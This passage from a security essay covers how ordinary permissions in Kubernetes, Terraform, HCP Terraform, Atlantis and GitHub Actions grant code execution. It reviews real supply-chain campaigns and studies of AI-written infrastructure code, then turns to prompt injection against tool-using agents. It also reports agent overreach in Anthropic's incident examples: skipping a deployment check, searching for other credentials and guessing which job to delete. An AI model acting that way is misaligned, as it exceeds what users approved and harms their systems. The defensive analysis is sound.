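| releaser's own namespace | releaser | create and change Deployments in shop, and through them use any account left there |
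| installer's own namespace | installer | change anything in the cluster |

In every row, the engineer's role contains the same rule, which lets her create Jobs in one namespace. An auditor who read only the verb and object type could not tell whether she can list a few pods or take over the cluster. An AWS administrator could use PassRole to let the engineer pass only the equivalent of *viewer*, which would give a similar result without separating the accounts.

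The same reasoning applies to Secrets and volumes. A Job in *viewer*'s namespace can mount only the Secrets stored there, so it can't mount the production database password unless a colleague has copied it into that namespace for convenience.

The engineer's Jobs can still run any program and connect to whatever the network allows. By default, Kubernetes lets pods in different namespaces connect to one another, so separating the accounts does not cut her Jobs off from the applications in shop. Her Jobs may also share a machine with a pod that runs as *installer*, and then the limit on what they can do depends on how well the containers are isolated. The Kubernetes project advises administrators to avoid running powerful pods alongside untrusted ones.

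The separation also relies on Kubernetes' own controllers, which work across namespaces. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports a confused deputy in the controller for StatefulSets, which are workloads whose copies keep a fixed identity. A user with write access to StatefulSets and one related type of object in a single namespace could get the controller to create a pod in another namespace. The project rated the flaw medium severity and fixed it in its September releases. The engineer in the example could not have used the flaw, because she could create only Jobs. A role with a wildcard for object types would have included both permissions needed to exploit it.

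## Infrastructure as code, where previewing a change can already run code

Terraform can run a caller's code while previewing changes, before it makes any of them, whereas the program in a Kubernetes manifest cannot run until the API server has accepted and stored the object. If a company lets many people preview changes and requires approval only to make them, it may therefore give all of those people the executor's full access.

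### What runs at each stage

HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* divides Terraform's work into three stages. The `init` command prepares the workspace, `plan` previews the changes, and `apply` makes them.

During `init`, Terraform downloads the modules and plugins that the files require. The plugins are called providers, and HashiCorp's *Manage plugins overview* notes that Terraform installs them by default without asking the user. This stage should only install modules and providers, but HashiCorp's *Terraform Allows Arbitrary File Write During Init Operation* describes a flaw, fixed in 2023, that let hostile files write to the disk during `init`. The same bulletin says that `plan` and `apply`, unlike `init`, are meant to execute the user's configuration.

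According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `plan` first reads the current state of the infrastructure. To do this, Terraform needs providers, which HashiCorp's *How Terraform works with plugins* describes as executable binaries. Giving Terraform a file that names a provider therefore gives it code to run.

The files can also contain data sources, which look up facts such as the ID of the latest approved machine image. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform can only read from data sources. It tries to do so during `plan`, and waits until `apply` only if the query depends on a value that isn't available yet, such as the address of a server that hasn't been created.

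Most Terraform data sources query a cloud platform or read a file, but the one in HashiCorp's External provider runs a program on the machine where Terraform is running. Teams use it to connect to services that have no provider. *Terraform CI code execution restrictions* (2022), from the Japanese online marketplace Mercari, pointed out that the program already runs during `plan`, and that a hostile contributor could also write a provider.

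| Stage | Purpose | Code from outside Terraform that can run |
|---|---|---|
| init | download providers and modules | none, by design |
| plan | work out and display the proposed changes | providers, and programs that data sources call |
| apply | make the changes | providers, and programs that the files call |

Terraform's `plan` is read-only only with respect to the infrastructure Terraform manages. It lists proposed changes without making them, and its data sources can only read that infrastructure. Neither restriction limits what a provider or an external program does while Terraform is collecting information. This can mislead administrators, much as the "get" permission on `nodes/proxy` in Kubernetes does.

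If a program copied a password while Terraform was preparing the list of changes, the list wouldn't show that either, because it contains only what Terraform proposes to do next.

### Plan permission on HashiCorp's hosted service

HCP Terraform is HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform. Customers divide their infrastructure into workspaces, each with its own variables and its own state, which is Terraform's record of what it manages. The variables may include credentials, and the state can contain database passwords.

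An administrator can give a team read, plan, write or admin permission on a workspace. HashiCorp's *Security model* warns that plan permission is equivalent to write permission from a security perspective, because `plan` and `apply` can both execute arbitrary code in the same security context, with access to all of the workspace's variables, files and state. An administrator who gives plan permission to a new employee or an automated tool, so that they can suggest changes but not make them, therefore also lets them run code with that access. HashiCorp offers plan permission as protection against accidental runs and does not intend it to stop malicious users.

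Plan permission is also equivalent to write permission under the earlier definition of authority. Someone with either permission can submit the same files *a*, and Terraform interprets them with the same credentials *c* in the same environment *e*. A program that runs during `plan` can use those credentials to change the infrastructure without waiting for `apply`. The two permissions would no longer be equivalent if a company ran Terraform itself and gave `plan` a read-only credential, though a hostile program could still copy whatever that credential let it read.

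Some of the service's other settings also restrict people but not the code they submit. Marking a variable as "sensitive" hides it in the web interface, but Terraform can still read it during a run. An administrator can stop a team from viewing the state, but HashiCorp notes that anyone who can upload files and start a run can access the state through that run. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, they have the authority to read the state without the permission.

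Many companies connect a workspace to a code repository, so that each commit or pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) automatically starts a plan. HashiCorp describes the files in a connected repository as "inherently trusted". HCP Terraform has no information about who may edit the repository, and does not match repository accounts to its own. An auditor who checks only the workspace's teams will therefore miss a contributor who has no HCP Terraform account but can start a plan by opening a pull request. Administrators can turn off plans for pull requests, and the service does not start them automatically for pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository in which outsiders usually prepare their changes.

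A threat model lists the attacks that designers intend a system to withstand. HashiCorp's covers eavesdropping on connections, unauthorized requests to the service, and interference between runs, which the service isolates in disposable environments. It excludes malicious files in connected repositories and malicious providers and modules, any of which could send a workspace's secrets elsewhere. It also excludes attempts to bypass the policy checks that customers can add, which HashiCorp calls guardrails.

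These exclusions cover some of the most obvious attacks, but it's hard to see how HashiCorp could promise to stop them. Customers use the service to run their own files with their own credentials, and by Rice's theorem, no check for harmful files can be perfect. HashiCorp instead tells customers to restrict who can edit the repository. The permission's name is harder to defend, since an administrator who hasn't read the security model could reasonably assume that "plan" only lets someone preview changes.

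The harm may also extend beyond one workspace, because workspaces can share their state with each other. They can also share HCP Terraform agents, which are programs (not AI agents) that customers install to let the service manage infrastructure on a private network. Hostile code in one workspace could steal a shared agent's token or alter the environment in which the other workspaces run. HashiCorp recommends a separate group of agents for sensitive workspaces.

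### Approval that comes too late

Atlantis is an open-source tool that runs Terraform in response to pull requests, usually on a company's own server with credentials for its infrastructure. By default, Atlantis runs `plan` automatically on each new pull request so that reviewers can read the proposed changes before anyone runs `apply`.

Atlantis' *Security* warns that requiring approval for `apply` is not enough if attackers can submit pull requests. A hostile provider or external program could steal the server's credentials during `plan`, before a reviewer opens the pull request.

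Atlantis requires an allowlist of the repositories it will work with. This keeps strangers from using the server with their own repositories, but it does not limit what a pull request to a permitted repository can contain. Atlantis also reads a repository's Atlantis settings from the pull request's branch, not the main branch. If the server accepts custom build commands, the person proposing a change can therefore also change the commands that process it.

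The Atlantis documentation offers three remedies. A team can build its approved providers into the server's image and block outgoing connections. It can run an internal provider registry, control who may publish to it and block access to the public internet. Or it can check the files before `plan` starts and reject any with a forbidden provider, data source or author. The team could also require a colleague's approval at that point.

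Restricting Terraform to an approved list of providers prevents a pull request from introducing others, including the External provider if the team leaves it off the list. Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder to send stolen credentials away, but Terraform still has to reach the cloud platform, so hostile code on the server might be able to use the credentials on that platform.

Requiring approval before `plan` runs addresses the problem more directly, but it makes the review harder. Terraform's preview turns hundreds of lines of configuration into a list of concrete changes, and a reviewer who has to approve the files first must judge them without that list.

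HashiCorp's guidance for AI agents has a similar difficulty. The company's server gives agents access to Terraform's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. HashiCorp's *Security model for Terraform MCP server* discusses prompt injection, hidden instructions in tool descriptions and tools that change after a user has approved them. The HashiCorp-hosted version of the server uses the caller's own token, so it can do only what that token allows.

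The guidance's threat model excludes the underlying AI model, including its training data and weaknesses. It also excludes the security of infrastructure that people deploy from the model's output. HashiCorp says people should always review that output before applying any change. But if an agent can submit files and start a plan, the files can run code before that review, even if the agent's token has only plan permission.

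### Injection through values, modules and edits

Infrastructure-as-code injection means getting an infrastructure tool to act on content that the tool's owner did not intend to trust. The content may be a value that a template inserts into a command, a module or provider that the configuration files load, or an edit to those files. Public cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate all three.

The company Coder makes software that uses Terraform to set up remote development environments. One of its modules took the address of a user's dotfiles, which are personal settings files, and passed it to shell commands without checking it. *CVE-2026-44454*, a July 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that a specially written address could run commands in the new environment.

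This was a small problem when users typed the address themselves, because they could already run commands in their own environments. But Coder also let people share links that filled in the settings and created an environment without asking for confirmation. An attacker could put a harmful address in such a link and would only need a user to click it.

Coder made the module reject special characters and removed the unsafe shell calls. It also added a dialog that shows the values from the link and waits for the user to confirm. The change to the module does more to fix the problem, because an address looks harmless and few people would notice anything wrong with one in a dialog. The address could run code only because the module passed it to a shell.

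Coder (2026) reported that on 31 August an attacker used a compromised key for Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other websites, to redirect some requests for Coder's module registry to the attacker's own server. For about 14 hours, that server returned altered modules that searched for cloud credentials and sent them away.

A customer could have run these modules without changing its existing modules or settings. Customers who created a template, or a new version of one, during those hours were most at risk. Others were probably unaffected because Coder's software normally keeps copies of modules it has already downloaded. Coder said that it fixed the problem the same day and that the attacker did not compromise its own code.

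Requesting an exact version of a module would not have helped. *Coder Registry Compromise*, from eSecurity Planet, explains that a version number specifies which release Terraform requests, but a compromised registry can send anything under that number. Terraform's lock file records cryptographic hashes that identify the exact contents of providers, but it does not track remote modules.

*Terraform Cloud token abuse turns speculative plan into remote code execution* (McBride, 2025) describes a case involving untrusted files. During a red-team exercise, an authorised simulated attack on a client, a team from the security firm Pen Test Partners found Terraform credentials but could not edit the repository that controlled the workspace the team was targeting. HCP Terraform refuses direct `apply` requests for such workspaces, so the client's infrastructure appeared safe unless the team could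 get a change into the repository.

Permission to run a plan was enough for the team to run its own code on the service during a preview and obtain temporary credentials for the client's cloud accounts. An attacker could have used those credentials to change the infrastructure without a commit, a review or an `apply`. The client had protected the repository, but the service also accepted files for preview from elsewhere.

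The credentials were short-lived, and McBride says the Google Cloud token lasted around an hour. This gives an attacker less time but does not reduce what the credentials allow. McBride recommends giving tokens fewer permissions and using policies that list the permitted providers and data sources, although HashiCorp does not consider its policy checks a security boundary.

### Mistakes in AI-written infrastructure code

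A well-meant edit can also do harm, and a growing share of edits come from AI agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure code in public GitHub repositories. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, or 23% of that month's total. These counts are probably low, because the researchers could only identify agents that left traces.

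Most of the agents' pull requests came from developers' own accounts, and only the individual commits showed signs of an agent. The median size of these pull requests was 302 changed lines, compared with 71 for people's pull requests. An estimated 14.2% of them broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a real difference. The share was 9.5% for pull requests that an agent openly submitted.

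*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares AI-written files with human-written ones more directly. Shaw gave 100 tasks to 12 model configurations, which produced 1,196 files. Shaw then ran three security scanners on these files and on 634 human-written templates. A finding means that a file breaks one of a scanner's rules, for example by omitting an encryption setting, and it may not be exploitable. Small files had more findings per resource regardless of who wrote them, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Among these, every configuration's files had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates.

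The choice of tasks makes this result weaker evidence against the models. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with a port open to the internet, so following the instructions would produce findings. Without those prompts, every configuration still exceeded the human rate, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.9. Only 15 prompts left security entirely up to the model, which Shaw considers too few to establish what models do by default. The human templates also came from only three public repositories, which included reference examples, and may be more carefully written than the average company's files.

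The gap was largest for files with a single resource, at 4.9 times the human rate. For files with 20 or more resources, it was 1.4 times, which was not statistically significant. Shaw points out that reviewers are least likely to read the single-resource files carefully.

A file can be valid Terraform and still be insecure. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 AWS tasks. WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, produced valid files 78% of the time, but none of the valid files compared across prompts passed every rule of the scanner Checkov. Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov in no cases when the prompt did not mention security and in 31 of 134 when it listed the relevant rules. Its passes on Trivy, a scanner that the researchers set to ignore minor findings, rose from 4 to 124.

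More detailed security advice did not always help. GPT-5.4 had 2 passes on Trivy without security advice, 51 with general advice and 24 with the detailed list. Vargas and colleagues attribute the drop to the model writing more complicated configurations in response to the detailed prompts.

Results were similarly uneven for Ansible, a tool that configures software on servers. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on writing code to install a common web server. Without security guidance, all 16 wrote code with security weaknesses, and none used Ansible's encrypted storage for passwords. When the prompt included the relevant security standards, 4 of the 16 produced compliant code. The best model met 95 to 100% of the requirements, compared with 23 to 43% for human-written code.

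Brief instructions had much less effect in an experiment with older models. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave 89 tasks designed to invite insecure code to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only 7% of the resulting scripts were secure. Telling the models to write secure code raised the share to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. Newer models may well do better on all these tests, but the experiments suggest that a team should state its security requirements in detail and still scan the code.

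Terraform's preview is much more useful against mistakes such as an open port or an overly broad role than against hostile code. These mistakes appear in the plan, so a reviewer can reject them before `apply`. Barrak and colleagues found that 24% of agents' pull requests that added resources to an existing module also broadened permissions. If such a change gives more permissions to the role that Terraform itself uses, every later run has those permissions, including runs that only compute a plan.

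## Build and release pipelines, and what their compromises show

Companies often run Terraform from a CI/CD pipeline, and the same pipeline may hold the credentials for publishing their software. Anyone who can get code into a pipeline run can use those credentials. An ordinary permission may be enough to get code in, such as being allowed to save a change to a file, post a bug report or release a new version of a free tool. Many of the public cases involve GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-sharing platform GitHub.

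### What a run can use

GitHub calls a pipeline a workflow. A file in the repository lists the events that start the workflow, such as a new commit (a saved change), and the steps to carry out. When one of those events occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine called a runner, which runs the steps. Some steps are shell commands written in the file, and others are actions, ready-made programs that the runner usually fetches from other people's repositories. The runner is the executor, and the workflow file is a code-bearing argument.

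Outsiders can trigger some GitHub Actions workflows. Owen (2026) explains in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that a workflow can start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or question), opens a pull request or leaves a comment. On most public repositories, anyone with a GitHub account can do these things.

A run may have several kinds of credentials. GitHub gives each run a token for working with the repository. Administrators can also store secrets, such as the password for a package registry, and the workflow file lists the ones it needs. StepSecurity, which sells pipeline security tools, points out that a workflow with the right permission can also obtain short-lived tokens for logging in to a cloud platform without a stored password. If a company provides its own runners, code in a run may also be able to use whatever else those machines can reach.

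Restricting one kind of credential does not restrict the others. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a malicious workflow that gave its own repository token no permissions but could still read the stored secrets. Whoever writes a workflow file chooses which secrets to request, much as whoever writes a Kubernetes manifest chooses a service account.

GitHub is more careful with code from strangers. A pull request from a fork of a public repository normally starts a run with a read-only token and no secrets. Maintainers who need more access, for example to label incoming pull requests automatically, can use the `pull_request_target` trigger instead. These runs have the main repository's token, its secrets and access to its cache (GitHub, 2026).

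An ordinary permission can put code into a run in three main ways. A developer can change the file that defines the workflow, or another file that the workflow runs. An outsider can post text that the workflow pastes into a script. The owner of an action can change the code that other people's workflows fetch under the same name.

### Changing the files that a pipeline runs

When a developer pushes a commit, GitHub reads the workflow file from that commit. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in June that an attacker with access to a repository could therefore change the file to run malicious code. Many companies require a colleague to approve a change before it joins the main version of the software, but pushing the change to a separate branch can start a workflow before the colleague has approved anything, as can happen with `plan` in Terraform.

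Attackers used this route in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that more than 500 GitHub accounts had committed a malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories since 7 October. Security firms call the campaign GhostAction. The attacker most likely had leaked access tokens, for example from malware on developers' computers. The attacker used one prominent developer's account to add the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

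Each of those commits was a permitted action, because the account's owner was allowed to change the repository. GitHub Actions then interpreted the new file, which was disguised as a security audit. The workflow collected the secrets that the repository's other workflows used. It also searched the repository's files and their history for cloud and AI credentials, including any that a developer had committed by accident and later deleted. It sent what it found to the attacker's server.

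Security firms found the campaign by looking for similar commits across public repositories. They had seen it before in September 2025, when GitGuardian traced hundreds of malicious commits to the same server. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostAction Supply Chain Attack Compromises 3000+ Secrets* reports that GitGuardian notified the affected users, and that 100 of the 817 repositories had already reverted the changes. Stolen secrets can still be used after the workflow is removed, so the owners also have to replace every credential it could read.

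A similar campaign called wfx, or wfx-loot, began on 10 November. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the security firm Aikido thinks a different attacker was probably responsible. But accounts hit by GhostAction in October were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx, and in more than 100 repositories the wfx attacker put the malware into GhostAction's workflow files.

Shared victims are weak evidence of a shared attacker, because stolen tokens circulate. McCarthy and Ramati distinguish GhostAction from Gheist, another campaign that planted workflows that autumn. They found that some of Gheist's victims had also been hit by an earlier campaign, Megalodon, and that the tokens they could trace came from password-stealing malware and earlier break-ins. GhostAction and wfx also used different methods. GhostAction left its workflow in place, while the wfx attacker usually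 removed the malicious change and the record of the run within a minute.

The campaigns compare as follows. The figures do not all measure the same thing, and most cover only what outsiders could see.

| Campaign | Period | Accounts used | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, first wave | reported September 2025 | 327 | 817 repositories |
| Megalodon | 18 May 2026 | | over 5,500 repositories |
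| GhostAction, second wave | 31 August to 30 September 2026 | 373 | 772 public repositories |
| Gheist | tracked from 15 September 2026 | over 850 | over 13,500 planted branches |
| GhostAction, third wave | from 7 October 2026 | over 500 | tens of thousands of repositories |
| wfx | from 10 November 2026 | 4,837 | 61,764 repositories probed, and malware ran in over 1,800 |

SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers made more than 5,700 malicious commits within six hours.

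StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the wfx attacker had valid tokens and used them as a developer would, to open pull requests and push commits, so the attack did not need a flaw in GitHub Actions. The attacker used harmless pull requests to test whether a token could write to a repository, then sent the malware only where it could run. Of the repositories Aikido counted, 10,431 did not belong to the account that opened the pull request. The account's owner was a collaborator or a member of the organization, so one developer's stolen token could expose other people's projects.

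Protecting the workflow file is not enough. In some repositories, the attacker left that file unchanged and put the malware in an ordinary script that the workflow already ran. Bouras and colleagues describe the same problem with pytest, where permission to edit a project's files becomes permission to run code.

According to Zorz, the malware also reached beyond GitHub, using stolen credentials to enter victims' AWS, Google Cloud and Azure accounts. It changed who could log in to some of the AWS and Azure accounts, so the attacker could return even after the owners replaced every stolen credential. Owners also have to find and undo those changes.

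Outsiders can sometimes use this route without stealing a token. They can't edit the main repository's workflow file, but a workflow started by `pull_request_target` may fetch the code in their pull request and run it with the main repository's secrets. GitHub calls this a "pwn request". A March warning on Openwall (2026), a security site that hosts mailing lists, described hackerbot-claw, an automated campaign that scanned public repositories for this and similar mistakes. In one case, a pull request to the project Akri added a harmful command to a script. The campaign compromised several well-known open-source projects.

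### Pasting a stranger's text into a script

A workflow often needs details of the event that started it. For example, when someone opens an issue, a workflow might copy the issue's title into the company's task tracker. The workflow's author can put a placeholder for the title in a shell script, and GitHub replaces it with the title before the shell starts. The shell may then run any commands in the title, as it could with the address in Coder's module.

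The workflow's author meant the issue title to be data, and a list of permitted operations would accurately describe the outsider's action as "open an issue". The template turns this harmless permission into permission to run code. It is safer to pass the title to the shell as a separate value, called an environment variable. The title then cannot change the script's commands, as long as the script handles it as text.

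The security firm Radware found an attacker trying this on many repositories. Owen's account, based on a report in The Register on 29 October 2026, describes at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories. The attacker posted most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. They came from 74 accounts. Many of these accounts had a genuine history of development work, so the attacker had probably taken those over. The targets included projects run by Google, Microsoft and GitHub.

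The attacker hid each command in a part of the post that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer reading the page would have seen nothing unusual. A workflow receives the raw text, including the hidden part. The commands tried to collect the run's environment variables, which often include passwords and tokens, and send them to the attacker.

Radware found evidence in the logs that the command ran in two cases. Its researchers could not establish whether the attacker gained write access to a repository or changed any software. They notified the maintainers of all the affected projects, and most of the repositories were fixed or closed. The researchers had been studying prompt injection when they found the posts, but the posts contained shell commands rather than instructions for an AI model.

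An AI tool helped create the same weakness in a repository belonging to Snowflake, a data-storage company. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes a workflow that copied the titles of new issues into Jira, the company's task tracker. The workflow originally passed each title to the shell as a separate value. On 18 June 2026, a commit co-authored by GitHub's AI code-fixing tool, Copilot Autofix, replaced this with a script that had each title pasted into it.

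The new script tried to neutralise quotation marks in the title. This had no effect on an attack, because GitHub had already pasted the title into the script before it ran. Any GitHub user could also start the workflow by opening an issue, despite a condition that looked like a restriction on who could start it. The condition compared the author of a pull request with the name of a particular bot, but opening an issue involves no pull request, so the result was the same for everyone.

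An AI security agent from the cloud security company Wiz found the flaw within five days, while taking part in Snowflake's vulnerability-reporting programme. The agent opened an issue with a specially written title and obtained a Jira token that gave it read access to Snowflake's engineering, compliance and vulnerability-report projects. When its first attempt failed with a syntax error, the agent worked out the cause and fixed it without help.

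Wiz reported the flaw on 23 June. Snowflake restored the safe method the same day and replaced the token, and its logs showed that only Wiz had used the flaw. A single change by a coding tool had given every GitHub user read access to internal company records, although the permissions on the repository and on Jira stayed the same.

### Fetching code by a name that can move

Workflows usually refer to an action by its repository and a version tag, such as "v4". The action's owner can move the tag to a different commit, even though it looks like a fixed version number. Users therefore receive corrections automatically, but anyone with write access to the action's repository can also change the code that runs in thousands of other people's pipelines without those people changing a file. A workflow can instead name the exact commit by its hash.

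The best-known case involved tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files altered by a commit or pull request. According to the advisory for CVE-2025-30066 in GitHub's database, the compromise affected an estimated 23,000-plus repositories. On 14 and 15 March 2025, several of the action's version tags pointed to a malicious commit. Pipelines that used those tags fetched the code and ran it as part of their normal work. The code wrote secrets from the runner into the workflow's logs, which anyone can read in a public repository.

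StepSecurity found the attack after its monitoring tool recorded an unexpected network connection during a run. The maintainers released a clean version, and the advisory told users to update, check the logs from those two days and replace any secrets that appeared in them. The attacker needed permission to move a tag, which an action's maintainers ordinarily have.

The same thing happened in May 2026 to actions-cool/issues-helper, an action for managing issues. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker moved every tag to a commit outside the project's normal history. According to blog.stephane-robert.info's *actions-cool/issues-helper*, the attacker moved 53 tags in just over three minutes, and another 15 tags of a second action in 39 seconds. Workflows that named a legitimate commit by its full hash were not affected. A person checking for new versions could not have reacted in time,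 and the version tags in users' files looked the same as before.

An attack can use more than one route. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how the group TeamPCP attacked Trivy, the security scanner that Vargas and colleagues used to check AI-written infrastructure code. In February, the group used a pull request to get its code into a workflow that had access to the main repository's secrets, and stole a powerful token. The project replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the group used its remaining access to move most of the version tags of two Trivy actions.

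Pipelines that used those tags ran the malicious code the next time they started. Researchers later estimated that the attack had exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. Police arrested two people in August. Some of the tokens Gheist used in the autumn came from this compromise, according to McCarthy and Ramati. One project's workflow had let an outsider supply code, and months later the resulting compromise was still affecting repositories that may never have accepted anything from that outsider.

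Two older attacks often mentioned alongside these worked differently. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that attackers had installed malware on the system that built its network-management product. The malware replaced part of the source code during each build, so SolarWinds signed and distributed a product that contained a back door. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it. Because the attackers altered the build system itself, even a perfect check on the arguments that developers supplied would not have stopped them.

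In 2021, an attacker altered a script from Codecov, whose tools measure how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' pipelines downloaded and ran the script, which sent their credentials to the attacker for about two months. A customer noticed that the script's hash did not match the one Codecov had published. The attacker changed Codecov's tool rather than anything the customers wrote, but for the customers the case is close to that of a moved tag, because their pipelines fetched the script from an address whose contents could change.

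### How many workflows are vulnerable

Incidents show that an attack route works, but not how many pipelines are open to it. In *ARGUS* (2023), Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues measured this for one type of flaw. Their tool marks values that an outsider can control, such as an issue title, and follows them through a workflow and the actions it uses. It reports a possible vulnerability if such a value can reach a place where the runner would execute it as code.

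The researchers applied the tool to 2,778,483 workflows, which used 31,725 different actions. They found serious code-injection flaws in 4,307 workflows and 80 actions. That is only about one workflow in 645, but it still gives thousands of targets to an attacker who can scan public repositories automatically. Because the tool followed values through the actions, it found more than seven times as many flaws as tools that only looked for known patterns in the workflow files.

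This figure does not cover moved tags or stolen tokens, and a workflow with no injection flaw can still be exposed to both. It is also three years old, and the current rate could be higher or lower. AI tools now write many more of these files and can remove an existing protection, as happened at Snowflake, but AI agents also make flaws easier to find.

The rate of successful attacks can't be worked out from the incidents either. Radware's two confirmed cases among 61 repositories don't establish that about 3% were vulnerable, because the attacker did not choose the repositories at random and the command may have run in others without leaving evidence. Reports seldom include attempts that failed quietly, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. Attacks can also look rarer than they are, because companies may never discover a theft or may keep it private.

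Attackers removed some of the missing evidence. The wfx attacker deleted the records of its runs, often leaving only a gap in their numbering. Outside researchers also have little view of private repositories, where companies keep much of their most valuable code. McCarthy and Ramati, who had access to some organizations' own logs, did see the attack succeed in private repositories. Most of the other counts come from firms that monitor public repositories and sell pipeline security, so they are best read as counts of visible activity.

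The number of affected repositories is also a poor measure of harm, because a malicious workflow in an abandoned hobby project may have no secrets to steal, while a single compromised run of a popular tool's release pipeline can reach thousands of users.

### GitHub's defaults and what they leave open

GitHub (2026) concluded in March that attackers were targeting pipelines as well as the software they build. It listed untrusted code, unmonitored workflows, compromised dependencies and credentials with too many permissions as recurring causes. Over the following months, it changed several defaults that had made each workflow's author responsible for safety.

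The change to `pull_request_target` is the most direct. GitHub announced in June that the latest version of its checkout action, which most workflows use to fetch code, would refuse the common forms of pwn request. It planned to extend this to all supported major versions in July. Workflows that refer to one of these versions by a movable tag would receive the protection automatically, which lets GitHub repair thousands of workflows at once, though movable tags also helped the attackers in the Trivy case. Workflows that name an exact commit need an update.

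GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) goes further, describing a plan to block this trigger in all public repositories from 2 December unless an administrator's policy explicitly allows it. GitHub had originally scheduled the change for 2 November. Private repositories and those shared only within a company keep the old behaviour.

On 28 July, GitHub (2026) introduced a different protection against malicious workflow files. GitHub now holds potentially malicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them. The collaborator must be logged in to the website to approve a run, so an attacker with only a stolen access token cannot approve it.

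This protection worked well against Gheist. McCarthy and Ramati found that GitHub had held every public run they checked, and none of the malicious code in those runs had executed. The attack succeeded in private repositories and on the version of GitHub that companies install on their own servers, where the protection did not apply. The hold was less effective against wfx, which ran in more than 1,800 repositories more than three months after GitHub introduced the hold. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because deciding which runs look malicious requires judging what a program will do.

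Administrators can also use a new allowlist, which GitHub released as a public preview in June, to specify who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub presents it as a fix for the weakness that let attackers run a modified workflow file, and it does block people and events that are not on the list. But a stolen token belonging to an approved developer would presumably pass the check, because the list does not limit what the workflow file contains, just as a Kubernetes role that permits creating pods does not limit what the pods contain.

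GitHub (2025) recommends that workflows name the exact commit of any code they fetch, and administrators can make this compulsory. Administrators can also block particular actions or versions, which helps once someone has identified a malicious release. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited until a release has been available for at least three days before proposing it, unless the update fixes a known security problem. The delay gives researchers time to find a malicious release, but it cannot protect a workflow that fetches a moved tag directly.

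None of these defaults makes it safe to paste a stranger's text into a script. A workflow that runs when someone opens an issue does not use `pull_request_target`, and its file may come from a trusted developer. Radware's researchers advise maintainers to treat all outside text as untrusted, give each workflow as few secrets as possible, and keep workflows that outsiders can start separate from those with powerful credentials. With that separation, a mistake like Snowflake's would still let a stranger run code, but the stranger could steal much less.

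## AI agents that write the argument, and checks on its value and origin

At Snowflake, a template inserted an outsider's text into a script. When an AI agent writes the script, an outsider's text can affect it without a template, because the model can read the text before writing.

A tool call is the text in which a model requests an operation by naming a tool and giving a value for each of the tool's arguments. Suppose a company gives an agent two tools, restart and run-job, and a user complains that the checkout service is slow. The model might call restart with the argument "checkout", or call run-job with a 40-line script it has just written. A framework, the ordinary software around the model, reads the call and runs the named tool's code with the model's values.

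Capability gating means choosing which tools the agent can see and call. Per-call authorization is a separate decision about whether a specific call, with its actual values, may go ahead. If the company relies on capability gating alone, the agent can restart any service the restart tool accepts and pass any script to run-job.

### Why an agent might send a harmful argument

The best-known cause is prompt injection. In an example from *ToolFence*, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, but a message from another source contains an instruction to use a different account. The agent still reads the bill and calls the payment tool, as expected, and only the account number changes, so checking the tool's name does not detect the attack.

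An agent can also choose a bad value by mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". Deleting a job was the right operation, but the agent guessed the argument. It searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

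In other cases, the model understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, one agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another got a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from a model pursuing its own goal. In March 2026, the company said it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test, but had caused no real-world harm.

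A check outside the model can test a value in the same way whatever led the agent to choose it, although different causes call for different repairs to the model. If a company allows payments to only three accounts, a fourth is wrong whether the agent got it from an attacker, misread an invoice or had a plan of its own. A check on where a value came from is more specialised. It works best against injection, where the value has a traceable outside source, and helps less when a model misuses information that the user supplied.

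### Three frameworks that leave the values to the developer

Developers rarely write the code around a model from scratch. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular packages: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. He read specific versions of their public code to see whether anything checks the argument values after the model calls a tool and before the tool acts.

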